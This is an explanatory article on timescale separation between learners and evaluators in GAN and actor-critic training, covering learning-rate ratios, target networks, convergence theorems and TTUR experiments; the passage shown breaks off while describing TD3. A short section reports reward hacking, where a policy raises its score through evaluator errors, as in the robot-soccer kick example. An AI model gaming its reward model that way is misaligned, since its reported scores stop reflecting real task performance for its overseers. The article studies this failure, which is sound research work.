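# Timescale separation and lagged evaluators in GAN and actor-critic training

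## Learned evaluators and the three kinds of lag

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and actor-critic reinforcement learning both train neural networks in pairs. One network, the policy, produces an output, such as an image or the torque for a robot's joint. The other, the evaluator, scores that output, and training adjusts the policy to raise the score. The policy and evaluator are called the generator and discriminator in a GAN, and the actor and critic in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Developers often train large language models in a similar way, with the language model as the policy and a reward model as the evaluator. The reward model is a network fitted to people's judgements of which answers are better.

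In GANs and actor-critic methods, the evaluator keeps learning while the policy trains against it, so each network's training problem changes as the other learns. Engineers therefore control the relative speeds of the two by using separate learning rates, updating the evaluator more often, delaying the policy's updates, or keeping slowly updated copies of the critic. Timescale separation means making one of two coupled learners change much more slowly than the other.

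"Lag" can refer to three arrangements that are easy to confuse. In the first, the policy changes slowly enough for the evaluator to keep up. In the second, an older copy of the critic computes the target values that the critic learns from. In the third, the evaluator stays fixed while the policy changes, so its scores are based on an earlier policy. The update equations show where each delay enters.

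### A generator and its discriminator

Take a GAN that learns to produce photographs of faces. The generator G(z; θ) turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and θ stands for all its adjustable weights. The discriminator D(x; w), with weights w, takes an image x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is a real photograph. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method with one value function for both networks:

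V(θ, w) = average of log D(x; w) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z; θ); w)) over generated images

The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it:

w ← w + β ∂V/∂w

θ ← θ − α ∂V/∂θ

The learning rates β and α set how far the evaluator and the policy, respectively, move along their gradients in one update. When the discriminator confidently classifies early samples as fake, the formula above gives the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore also proposed training the generator to increase the average of log D(G(z; θ); w) instead, which has the same fixed point but gives a much stronger gradient early in training.

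In the ideal game, the generated images end up with the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach this outcome. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold for neural networks, and alternating gradient steps are practical methods rather than exact solvers.

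### An actor and its critic

The standard actor-critic example is DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) applied to more than 20 simulated physics tasks. The actor μ(s; θ) takes a state s, such as a set of joint angles, and outputs an action a, such as a set of torques. The environment then produces a reward r and a next state s′. The critic Q(s, a; w) estimates the return, which is the sum of all rewards from that point on, each multiplied by a factor γ for every step of delay. With the paper's setting of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37%.

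The critic never sees the true return. It learns by bootstrapping, which means training a value estimate towards a reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state:

y = r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′; θ⁻); w⁻)

The weights w⁻ and θ⁻ belong to target networks, older copies of the critic and the actor that exist only to compute y. One round of training then makes three changes:

w ← w − β ∂/∂w of the average of (y − Q(s, a; w))²

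θ ← θ + α × the average of ∂Q(s, a; w)/∂a × ∂μ(s; θ)/∂θ, taken at a = μ(s; θ)

w⁻ ← τw + (1 − τ)w⁻ and θ⁻ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes the actor's update. The actor outputs an action, the critic scores it, and a backward pass through the critic gives the direction to change the action to raise its score. That direction is backpropagated through the actor, and only the actor's weights change.

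The averages are over small batches drawn at random from a replay buffer, which stored up to a million past transitions in DDPG. Random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive transitions. Older versions of the actor chose many of the stored actions, but this does no harm in principle, because y is computed with the target actor's current action in s′.

### Tracking error and exploitation

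Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the score p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) is the density of real images at x and q(x) is the density of generated ones. Suppose faces with glasses are three times as common in the data as in the generator's output. The best score for such a face is 0.75. If the generator then catches up, the best score drops to 0.5, but the actual discriminator keeps returning 0.75 until its own updates lower the score. This difference of 0.25 is a tracking error, the gap between the current evaluator and the best one for the current policy. Until the discriminator corrects this error, the gradient keeps pushing the generator to produce even more faces with glasses.

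A critic also has to track the actor, because the return of an action depends on what the actor does afterwards. A reward model has to track the policy for a different reason. The right score for an answer does not depend on which model wrote it, so an ideal reward model would never need updating. But a real one learns from a limited set of judgements, and there is little reason to expect it to stay accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. For a reward model, tracking means staying accurate on the answers the policy currently produces.

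GANs are the hardest case for a lagged evaluator. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) makes the reason precise by describing a GAN as an actor-critic system in an environment that randomly shows either a real image or the actor's image, and gives a reward of 1 for the real one and 0 for the other. The actor cannot affect the reward, but the critic cannot learn this from examples, so it assigns value to features that predict reward. The actor then moves towards those features, and the critic must lower their value. Each update to the actor therefore tends to make the scores that prompted it wrong. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a better action can increase the reward, so the critic's earlier estimate of its value may remain roughly right.

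Exploitation, also called reward hacking, happens when the policy raises its score through the evaluator's errors, without getting better at the intended task. Hausknecht and Stone encountered a crude form of it in simulated robot soccer, where a kick has a power between 0 and 100. When nothing enforced these limits, the actor's outputs routinely exceeded them after a few hundred updates and grew toward extremely large values, because the critic's gradient kept pushing them higher. The critic was learning throughout, so exploitation can occur even when the evaluator is not frozen. One of their remedies was to shrink the gradient as an output neared a limit and reverse it once the output passed that limit.

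*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how GAN training can fail when one network gets too strong for the other. If the generator is too strong, it may exploit weaknesses in the discriminator and produce only a few types of sample, a failure known as mode collapse. If the discriminator is too strong, it detects every fake and leaves the generator without a useful gradient.

### Slowing the policy behind the evaluator

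The most direct way to limit tracking error is to make the policy move less between evaluator updates. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (TTUR), did this by giving the generator and discriminator separate learning rates. They started from the premise that the discriminator converges when the generator is fixed or changes slowly enough, and with some further assumptions they proved convergence to a local equilibrium. The usual example of such rates comes from Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), who used 0.0004 for the discriminator and 0.0001 for the generator in *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks*, with one discriminator update per generator update.

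Zhang and colleagues chose unequal learning rates partly to avoid raising the update ratio (the number of evaluator updates per policy update), an older method that takes more computation. Goodfellow and colleagues had included this ratio in the original algorithm as a parameter k, and used k = 1 because it took the least computation. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, whose evaluator returns an unbounded score instead of a probability, used a ratio of five. The survey *Regularization Methods for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) treats extra updates and unequal rates as two simple ways to create the same imbalance. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the image generator BigGAN, combined the two. It used rates of 0.0002 and 0.00005 with two discriminator updates per generator update, the best of the ratios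 tested between one and six.

Reinforcement learning has its own version, the delayed policy update. TD3, a successor to DDPG that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), updates the actor only once every d critic updates, with d = 2. The Wasserstein GAN gets its update ratio from extra critic training, while TD3 trains the critic once per step of experience and gives the actor half as many updates. Fujimoto and colleagues call the result a two-timescale algorithm, although both networks have the same learning rate of 0.001. DDPG updates both networks at every step but uses different learning rates, 0.0001 for the actor and 0.001 for the critic.

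None of these settings measures tracking error directly. In Heusel and colleagues' own experiments with DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, the generator's learning rate was 5 to 50 times *larger* than the discriminator's. They point out that a learning rate does not translate directly into how much one network disturbs the other. Two networks with different shapes and losses can change at very different speeds under the same learning rate.

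### Giving the critic older values to learn from

Target networks delay the critic's learning, but the actor still learns from the current critic. In the equations for DDPG, the older weights w⁻ and θ⁻ appear only in y, while the actor's update uses w, the critic's current weights. TD3 works the same way. It keeps two critics and uses the lower of their two target values to form y, but it updates the actor to increase the first critic's current estimate.

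The delay is used because the critic bootstraps, meaning that it supplies part of its own training target. *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* (Sigaud and Stulp, 2018) compares this to a regression whose target changes each time the fit improves. An older copy of the critic keeps the target steadier. DDPG took the idea from DQN, an Atari-playing system that kept the copy fixed for many updates and then replaced it whole. DDPG instead uses Polyak averaging, which moves the copy a small fraction τ of the way towards the current network at every update. The copies start out identical to the networks they follow, as *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) explains, and then lag behind them.

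How far the copy lags behind the current network depends on τ. If the current network jumped to new weights and stayed there, a copy with DDPG's τ of 0.001 would need about 690 updates to cover half the distance. With TD3's τ of 0.005, it would need about 140. TD3 updates its copies only when it updates the actor, which happens every second critic update, so covering half the distance would take about 280 critic updates.

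If the target copy never changed, the current critic would still learn and the actor would still be trained to increase the critic's estimates, but those estimates would include only one step of real reward. The frozen copy's guesses would supply the rest. When the copy changes slowly, τ limits how quickly information about a reward spreads back to earlier states. The critic also learns the value of taking an action now and following a slightly older actor afterwards, so target networks can add to tracking error indirectly. Lillicrap and colleagues accepted that the delay may slow learning because they judged the gain in stability to be far greater. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025), a more recent application of DDPG, gives the same reason for using the copies, which is that they make the training values vary more smoothly.

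This device is not useful for GANs, according to Pfau and Vinyals. A generated image does not lead to a next state, so the discriminator's training target is the known label, real or generated, and does not depend on the discriminator's own estimates.

### Averaging that stays outside the loop

GAN practitioners do keep a slow average of weights, and the formula looks the same, which invites confusion. The average here is of the generator:

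θ(avg) ← ρ θ(avg) + (1 − ρ)θ

A typical decay ρ is 0.9999, equivalent to a τ of 0.0001. The difference is that neither the generator's update nor the discriminator's uses θ(avg). *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues, 2018) stresses that the averaging happens outside the training loop and does not affect the dynamics of the game. BigGAN likewise used the average only at sampling time.

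Yazıcı and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy game in which one player raises xy by changing x and the other lowers it by changing y. In continuous time the players circle the solution forever. On a circle of radius 1, a moving average of their positions with a decay of 0.999 swings by only about 0.001, while the players keep circling at full radius. Such averaging can greatly improve the model that people save, but it cannot reduce tracking error and does not affect whether the policy exploits the evaluator during training.

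### Leaving the evaluator out of date

The remaining kind of lag affects the scores that the policy is trained to increase. A frozen evaluator is trained once and not updated while the policy trains against it, as is often the case with reward models for language models. Refitting the evaluator, or training it again on outputs of the current policy, brings it up to date for a while. At the opposite extreme, some reinforcement learning algorithms discard the critic after each policy update and learn it again from fresh samples. Sigaud and Stulp call these critics transient and distinguish them from persistent critics, which carry over from one iteration to the next.

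Arjovsky and colleagues note that the best GAN generator against a fixed discriminator puts all its output on the points that the discriminator scores highest. In theory, a generator trained against a fixed discriminator for long enough would lose the variety of the data, however good the discriminator was when its own training stopped. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. Whether a frozen reward model does comparable damage over a training run of ordinary length is an empirical question.

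An evaluator's data can also make it partly out of date. Pfau and Vinyals tried a replay buffer for GANs, which showed the discriminator old generated images along with new ones, but they could not get correct samples in the long run, even for simple distributions. The formula for the best discriminator suggests that this happens because q(x) then describes a blend of past and current generators, so the scores fit that blend better than the current generator.

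### The usual settings

| Schedule | What is slowed | Relative to what | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning rates (TTUR) | Generator | Discriminator | 0.0001 against 0.0004, one update each (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Higher update ratio | Generator | Discriminator or critic | Five evaluator updates per generator update (Arjovsky and colleagues) |
| Delayed policy updates | Actor, and the target networks with it | Critic | One actor update per two critic updates (Fujimoto and colleagues) |
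| Target networks with Polyak averaging | Copies that supply the critic's training values | Current critic and actor | τ = 0.001 (Lillicrap and colleagues) or 0.005 (Fujimoto and colleagues) |
| Frozen or rarely refitted evaluator | The evaluator itself | Policy | No updates during policy training, or refitting at intervals |
| Averaged generator weights | Only the saved copy of the generator | Generator in training | Decay of 0.9999 (Yazıcı and colleagues) |

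Practice with these schedules supports three views. The first is that the evaluator should learn faster than the policy, so that its scores stay close to the best available for the current policy. TTUR is based on this view. The second is that some lag helps by stabilizing training, and target networks are the main evidence for it. The third is that equal speeds, or even a faster policy, can work as well or better. The DCGAN learning rates are some evidence for this, though Heusel and colleagues see no conflict between those rates and their theory. The choice among the three depends on how closely the evaluator must follow the current policy, and on whether the policy exploits a lagging evaluator less or more.

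## The case for an evaluator that learns faster than the policy

If the evaluator could finish learning before each change to the policy, every policy update would use the most accurate scores available. Policy iteration, a classic reinforcement learning method, does this by fully evaluating each policy before improving it. Training a neural network to completion after every policy update would take far too much computation. Two-timescale stochastic approximation gives conditions under which the evaluator and policy can both update at every step and still reach the same result.

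### How a slow policy keeps the tracking error small

Stochastic approximation is the theory of procedures that search for the solution of an equation in small steps, using noisy measurements. Stochastic gradient descent is the most familiar example. For an evaluator and a policy that learn together, the updates are:

w ← w + b(n) × (g(θ, w) + noise)

θ ← θ + a(n) × (h(θ, w) + noise)

Here n counts the updates. The function g gives the average direction that improves the evaluator for the current policy, and h gives the average direction in which the evaluator's scores move the policy. The noise comes from estimating both directions from small random batches. The rates b(n) and a(n) replace the constants β and α in the GAN and DDPG equations, and they shrink as training proceeds.

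Each learner's rates must sum to infinity over all updates, so that it can move as far as it needs to, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The two-timescale condition is that a(n)/b(n), the ratio of the policy's rate to the evaluator's, tends to zero. For example, a(n) = 1/n and b(n) = 1/n^(2/3) satisfy all three conditions. The policy's rate is then a tenth of the evaluator's after 1,000 updates and a hundredth after a million.

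The length of a stretch of training can be measured by the sum of the evaluator's learning rates. Over a stretch just long enough for the evaluator to settle, the policy's learning rates add up to a much smaller total, which goes to zero as a(n)/b(n) does. The policy therefore stays almost fixed while the evaluator settles. With θ fixed, the evaluator's average motion follows the differential equation dw/dt = g(θ, w). If this equation has a stable resting point λ(θ), the evaluator settles there. That point is the evaluator's optimum for the policy θ, so the tracking error is the distance between w and λ(θ).

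The policy moves so slowly that the evaluator is practically always at λ(θ). On average, the policy therefore follows dθ/dt = h(θ, λ(θ)), the path it would take with a perfectly up-to-date evaluator.

A simple case shows how large the tracking error is during training. Suppose the evaluator has one weight and closes a fraction b of the gap to its optimum at each update, while the policy's movement shifts that optimum by a × v. The gap stops growing when the evaluator closes as much as the policy adds, so b × gap = a × v, and the gap is v × a/b. Halving the policy's rate halves this lag. Doubling the evaluator's rate also halves it, but increases the random error in the weight, which grows roughly with √b. With the rates in the example, a/b and √b both shrink like 1/n^(1/3), so neither lag nor noise comes to dominate.

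*Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) turned the argument into a theorem. It analyzes the pair of updates through a "singular" differential equation, in which the evaluator's half runs infinitely fast in the limit. As Heusel and colleagues restate it, the theorem requires g and h to change at a bounded rate, the noise to average out, and the weights to stay bounded. For every θ, the evaluator must also have a single resting point λ(θ) that attracts it from any starting position and moves smoothly as θ changes. The policy's reduced equation must have a single attracting point θ*. Under these conditions, the pair converges to θ* and λ(θ*) with probability one.

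The proof treats the moving policy as a disturbance to the evaluator's equation. The disturbance eventually becomes too small to stop the evaluator from settling, but the theorem gives no estimate of when.

A slow policy also benefits from averaging over the evaluator's noise. Heusel and colleagues cite a result by Mokkadem and Pelletier that, when the pair converges, the policy's error shrinks like √a(n) and the evaluator's like √b(n), apart from logarithmic factors. With the example rates, that is 1/n^(1/2) for the policy and 1/n^(1/3) for the evaluator, so the policy ends up more precise than the evaluator.

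When both learning rates shrink at the same pace, the comparable general results are weaker. They show only that the two learners keep returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, and Heusel and colleagues warn that this neighbourhood can be very large. In Di Castro and Meir's version for actor-critic methods, the neighbourhood shrinks as the critic's rate is multiplied by a larger constant. This suggests a faster critic helps even when the ratio of the rates never goes to zero.

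### Why the critic's features must fit the policy

Borkar's theorem leaves open whether λ(θ) is a useful evaluator. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) addressed this question for actor-critic methods in a conference paper and gave the full convergence proofs in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2003). Their actor chooses actions at random, with probabilities π(a | s; θ) that depend on its weights θ. Their critic is linear, meaning that its output is a sum of fixed functions, called features, each multiplied by an adjustable weight.

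They start from a known formula for the gradient of the policy's long-run performance J:

∇J(θ) = average of Q(s, a) × ψ(s, a), where ψ(s, a) = ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits, and Q(s, a) is the true value of taking action a in state s. (Konda and Tsitsiklis minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward, which only changes the sign.) Q may have millions of values, one for each state-action pair, but the vector ψ has only as many components as the policy has weights, and Q affects the gradient only through its average product with each component. Any part of Q that is orthogonal to all the components under this average contributes nothing, so the critic has to learn only the projection of Q onto their span.

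For example, in a problem with one state and two actions, a policy with a single weight θ chooses action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is currently one half. ψ is therefore 0.5 for action 1 and −0.5 for action 2. If the actions are worth 10 and 4, the gradient is 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.5. A critic whose only feature is ψ converges to the values 3 and −3. Both are far from the true values, but the difference between them is correct, and they give the same gradient.

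Now suppose the critic's only feature is a constant. The best it can do is converge to 7 for both actions, which makes the policy gradient zero. The policy learns nothing from this critic, even though the critic has no tracking error. A fast evaluator is useful only if its optimum contains the information the policy needs.

Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore require the critic's features to span a space that contains every component of ψ. Researchers call such features compatible with the policy. The simplest choice is to use the components of ψ themselves, which gives the critic one weight for each actor weight. Extra features can help when some components of ψ are nearly zero or nearly duplicate each other.

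Since ψ depends on θ, the features change whenever the actor does. If action 1 in the example becomes 90% likely, ψ changes to 0.1 and −0.9, and the same critic weight now gives different values. A slow actor keeps these changes small enough for the critic to adjust to. Konda and Tsitsiklis point out that a critic can also accumulate information from many past episodes as long as the policy changes slowly, unlike one that starts afresh in each episode.

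Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that this kind of critic tracks the policy. If the policy stayed fixed, the critic's weights would converge to a known limit that depends on θ. When the policy changes slowly, the distance between the weights and that moving limit goes to zero. The proof requires the features to remain clearly independent for every θ. It also requires the environment to settle into a steady pattern at a uniform rate under every policy, which Konda and Tsitsiklis describe as one of their most restrictive assumptions.

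Their condition on the rates is a little stronger than Borkar's, requiring the sum of (a(n)/b(n))^d to be finite for some positive d. A ratio that shrinks like a power of n meets this condition, but a ratio of 1/log n fails for every d. They also scale down the actor's step when the critic's weights are large, so that an unstable critic cannot move the policy far in the wrong direction.

The resulting guarantee depends on how much the critic bootstraps. If the critic uses only observed costs, the gradient of the policy's performance repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, though the theorem does not rule out growth in between. If the critic bootstraps, the gradient's norm repeatedly falls below a small threshold ε, provided the critic bootstraps little enough for that ε. A faster critic does not remove this remaining error, because the error is in the limit to which the critic converges.

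### What the TTUR theorem assumes

The convergence theorem behind TTUR is Borkar's, as Heusel and colleagues acknowledge. Their contribution was to set out what its conditions would mean for a GAN and to argue that a GAN can meet them.

| Assumption | In plain words | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both networks' gradients change at a bounded rate as the weights change | Smooth activation functions such as ELU can satisfy this, but ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, does not |
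| A2 | Both rates shrink at a suitable pace, and a(n)/b(n) goes to zero | Practitioners commonly use constant rates, so the ratio never changes |
| A3 | The noise in the gradients averages zero and has bounded variance | Reasonable for randomly drawn batches if the gradients are bounded |
| A4 | For each generator, the discriminator has a stable local optimum that moves smoothly as the generator changes, and the generator has a stable local optimum against that discriminator | Unproven for ordinary networks, though weight decay can help |
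| A5 | The weights of both networks stay bounded | The loss or weight decay usually ensures this |

The theorem depends mainly on assumption A4, which includes the premise that the discriminator settles when the generator is fixed. Given that premise, the theorem shows that the discriminator also settles when the generator changes slowly enough. It does not show that a discriminator network settles when the generator is fixed. Konda and Tsitsiklis could derive this property from the structure of a linear critic, but for a GAN it is assumed. Because it is assumed, no step of the proof uses the particular form of the loss, and the theorem applies to any GAN loss.

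Borkar's version required an optimum that attracts the evaluator from everywhere, which is implausible for a neural network. Heusel and colleagues relaxed this to a local optimum using a later theorem by Karmakar and Bhatnagar. That theorem requires the evaluator's weights to eventually stay within a bounded part of the region from which the optimum attracts them. It doesn't cover a discriminator that training has pushed out of this region, however slowly the generator moves afterwards.

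A4 can fail when the generator is perfect, which is the solution training is meant to find. The best discriminator then returns 0.5 everywhere. Its output is flat, the second derivatives are zero, and the equilibrium is not stable. Heusel and colleagues propose weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to restore stability. They describe a similar problem under mode collapse. If real and generated images do not overlap, the best discriminator returns 1 where there are only real images and 0 where there are only generated ones. It is flat in both regions, so the generator gets no gradient even though the discriminator is fully up to date, as with the critic that had only a constant feature.

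Ordinary GAN training also violates several of the other assumptions. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Sharma, 2023) examined published code for early GANs and noted leaky ReLU activations in DCGAN's discriminator. Leaky ReLU has the same kind of jump in its slope as ReLU. Heusel and colleagues used DCGAN in half of their comparisons.

The DCGAN code also uses Adam, an optimizer that averages past gradients and divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient. Heusel and colleagues extended their analysis to Adam by showing that it behaves like a heavy ball rolling with friction. This result requires Adam's averaging parameters to approach one as the learning rate shrinks, so that it averages over ever longer stretches of training, but standard Adam keeps these parameters fixed. The extension also assumes that the typical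 size of the gradients stays constant, which is doubtful when each network keeps changing the other's training problem.

The argument still has some value when the rates are constant. In the one-weight example, a constant ratio leaves a lag of v × a/b, which still shrinks as the policy slows down near a solution. But the theorem no longer guarantees convergence, and only experiments can show whether a particular pair of rates keeps the lag small.

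### Which network was faster in the experiments

To compare image generators, Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which later became a standard measure. They passed 50,000 generated images and the training images through Inception, a trained image classifier, and recorded the mean m and covariance C of its internal features for each set. With the subscript r for real images, the distance is:

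FID = |m − m_r|² + trace(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^(1/2))

A lower FID is better. They trained each image model eight times with equal learning rates and eight times with separate ones, and tuned the rates in both cases. Besides DCGAN, they used WGAN-GP, a successor to the Wasserstein GAN. For WGAN-GP models that generate text, they compared the frequencies of short character sequences with those in real text, again with lower scores being better. These are the best scores they reported in 2017:

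| Model and data | Equal rate | TTUR rates (discriminator, generator) | Larger TTUR rate | Score with equal rates | Score with TTUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA faces | 0.0005 | 0.00001, 0.0005 | Generator, 50 times | 21.4 | 12.5 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0001, 0.0005 | Generator, 5 times | 37.7 | 36.9 |
| DCGAN, SVHN house numbers | 0.00005 | 0.00001, 0.0001 | Generator, 10 times | 21.4 | 12.5 |
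| DCGAN, LSUN bedrooms | 0.00005 | 0.00001, 0.0001 | Generator, 10 times | 70.4 | 57.5 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0003, 0.0001 | Discriminator, 3 times | 29.3 | 24.8 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN bedrooms | 0.0001 | 0.0003, 0.0001 | Discriminator, 3 times | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| WGAN-GP, text (4-grams) | 0.0001 | 0.0003, 0.0001 | Discriminator, 3 times | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| WGAN-GP, text (6-grams) | 0.0001 | 0.0003, 0.0001 | Discriminator, 3 times | 0.77 | 0.74 |

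Separate rates gave a better score in every row, although the gain on CIFAR-10 with DCGAN was small. (The scores for CelebA and SVHN are identical in the original as well.) With equal rates, DCGAN learned faster at first, but all its runs on CelebA and LSUN later diverged.

In all four DCGAN rows, however, the generator had the higher learning rate. On CelebA, TTUR kept the generator's rate at 0.0005 and cut the discriminator's to a fiftieth of its former value. On CIFAR-10, it left the discriminator's rate unchanged and raised the generator's fivefold. On SVHN and LSUN, it lowered the discriminator's rate and raised the generator's. Judging by the learning rates, each improvement came from making the evaluator slower relative to the generator.

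The WGAN-GP rows may support the theory less than their learning rates suggest. TTUR set the discriminator's rate at three times the generator's but updated the discriminator only once per generator update. The runs with equal rates followed the original WGAN-GP code, which updates the discriminator five times per generator update for images and ten times for text. Per generator update, the discriminator could therefore take five steps of 0.0001 in the equal-rate image runs and one step of 0.0003 in the TTUR runs. By this rough count, TTUR *reduced* the discriminator's lead. It also made each generator update faster, and Heusel and colleagues compared the methods by wall-clock time. Some of the gain may come from fitting more generator updates into the same number of hours.

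Heusel and colleagues defend the DCGAN rates by arguing that a learning rate alone does not show how much one network disturbs the other. They say the disturbance also depends on the generator's loss, its architecture, the optimizer, regularization, the difficulty of the task, and the strength of the error signal that reaches the generator. To illustrate this, they trained DCGAN on CelebA with a rate of 0.0005 for both networks, and the discriminator's loss fell while the generator's rose.

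This is a fair point about learning rates, but if either network may have the larger rate, the rates alone cannot show whether a run satisfied the two-timescale condition. The DCGAN rates are harder to reconcile with that condition because DCGAN used Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of gradient size and so cancels much of the effect of a weak error signal. A 50 times larger rate probably did move the generator's weights much further per update. The generated images could still have changed little, but that would have to be measured. Heusel and colleagues judged stability by whether FID kept falling, which does not measure how far the discriminator was from its optimum.

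The experiments support the more modest conclusion that tuning the two rates separately works better than forcing them to be equal. This is not surprising, since a search over two rates can include every setting in which they are equal.

The toy problem from Heusel and colleagues has the same difficulty. One player changes x to lower (1 + x²)(100 − y²), the other changes y to raise it, and the solution is x = y = 0. A rate of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y converged fastest, which they present as the advantage of two timescales. But near the solution the gradient is about 200x for the first player and 2y for the second, so at these rates both players close 2% of their remaining distance per update and are equally fast. Equal rates of 0.01 would make x jump from one side of the solution to the other without getting closer, and equal rates of 0.001 would leave y closing only 0.2% of its distance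 per update. The best y is also 0 whatever x is, so y has no moving target to track.

Heusel and colleagues also tested TTUR on BEGAN, a GAN that keeps the losses of its two networks in a fixed proportion during training. BEGAN learned about as well with separate learning rates as with equal ones. They explain that balancing the losses also ties the two networks' gradients together, so adjusting the learning rates cannot by itself separate the timescales.

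### Guarantees for runs of finite length

The theorems so far describe what happens after infinitely many updates. More recent work bounds the errors after a given number of updates. Two results from 2026 give such bounds for two-timescale learning with high probability, so they apply to nearly every individual run and not just to the average over runs.

*Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) bounds the tracking error itself, with separate terms for random noise, correlation between successive states, and the error caused by the policy's movement. With a policy rate of 1/n and an evaluator rate of 1/n^(2/3), the tracking error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. This matches the one-weight example, where these rates balanced lag against noise. At this rate, cutting the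 error to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many updates.

One actor-critic algorithm, whose policy weights must stay within fixed limits, converges much faster. The gap between the policy's value and the best value possible within those limits shrinks like (log n)/n, and the critic's error shrinks like (log n)/√n. The speed comes from special features of the problem: the best policies lie on the boundary of the allowed region, and the updates push the policy firmly towards it. The critic's optimum is the same everywhere on that part of the boundary, so it stops moving once the policy gets there.

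The separation between the two learners is also very mild in this case. The critic's rate exceeds the actor's by a factor proportional to log n, and log n is only about 14 after a million updates. Konda and Tsitsiklis's condition on the rates excludes this, so the stronger separation they required is not always necessary.

All of these results assume that the evaluator has an optimum and moves towards it. Singh and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the evaluator's average update is a contraction, meaning that for any fixed policy, each full update would bring two different evaluators closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The standard example is a critic that stores a separate value for each state and action, since discounting shrinks its errors. A neural network is not guaranteed to have this property. The contraction assumption plays the same role as A4, and the proof then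 shows how closely the evaluator follows its optimum when that optimum moves.

Panda and Bhatnagar (2026), in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, bound the policy's error instead. They use a linear critic and a policy trained to maximize average reward over an endless run, with learning rates at update n proportional to 1/n for the actor and 1/√n for the critic. They show that after some number of updates n₀, the policy's weights enter a region around the optimum and, with high probability, never leave it. The region's radius shrinks roughly like 1/n₀^(1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many updates. The full bound also has a term for the critic's approximation error (the gap between the best linear critic and the true values), which does not shrink with further training.

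They also assume that the policy's performance is a strongly concave function of its weights, meaning it has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere around it. A policy network doesn't fit this description, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes its weights but not its behaviour. The best policy therefore generally appears at several separate settings of the weights.

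Panda and Bhatnagar tested the algorithm on three small benchmark tasks (balancing a pole, crossing a frozen lake and playing blackjack), and the distance to the estimated optimum fell steadily in all of them. They had no formula for the optimum, so they estimated it by running the same algorithm for much longer and averaging the results. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm converges, but it doesn't independently confirm that it converges to the optimum.

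Proofs that separate timescales beat equal speeds are harder to find. Panda and Bhatnagar's own survey of earlier work lists a two-timescale method that needs on the order of ε^(−2.5) samples to reach an accuracy of ε, and a single-timescale method that needs only on the order of ε^(−2). According to *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026), separate timescales may make convergence easier to prove, but practical implementations rarely use them.

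Researchers still use Borkar's method to prove that new algorithms converge. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, applied it to an actor-critic algorithm that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable returns, and they left its finite-sample rates as an open problem. Their proof requires the estimated penalty to stay within fixed bounds but not to be accurate. A policy whose evaluator keeps up with it can therefore converge even if the evaluator's estimates of risk are wrong.

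## Delayed policy updates and extra critic updates

Deep reinforcement learning usually keeps both learning rates constant, whereas the convergence theorems require the critic's rate to keep growing relative to the actor's. Practitioners instead update the critic more often than the actor, in a fixed ratio, either by skipping some actor updates or by adding critic updates.

Skipping actor updates raises the ratio of critic to actor updates without changing how much the critic trains per environment step. Extra critic updates raise both this ratio and the update-to-data ratio, the number of updates per environment step. The critic then fits the same stored experience more often, which causes other problems.

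### How TD3 delays its actor

Fujimoto and colleagues designed TD3 to limit the errors that build up in a critic. It changes DDPG's training round by adding a small random amount to the target actor's proposed action, using the lower of two target critics' scores in y, and updating the actor and the target networks only every second step (d = 2).

The random shift trains the critics to give similar actions similar values. This makes it harder for the actor to settle on a narrow peak that exists only in the critic's estimates.

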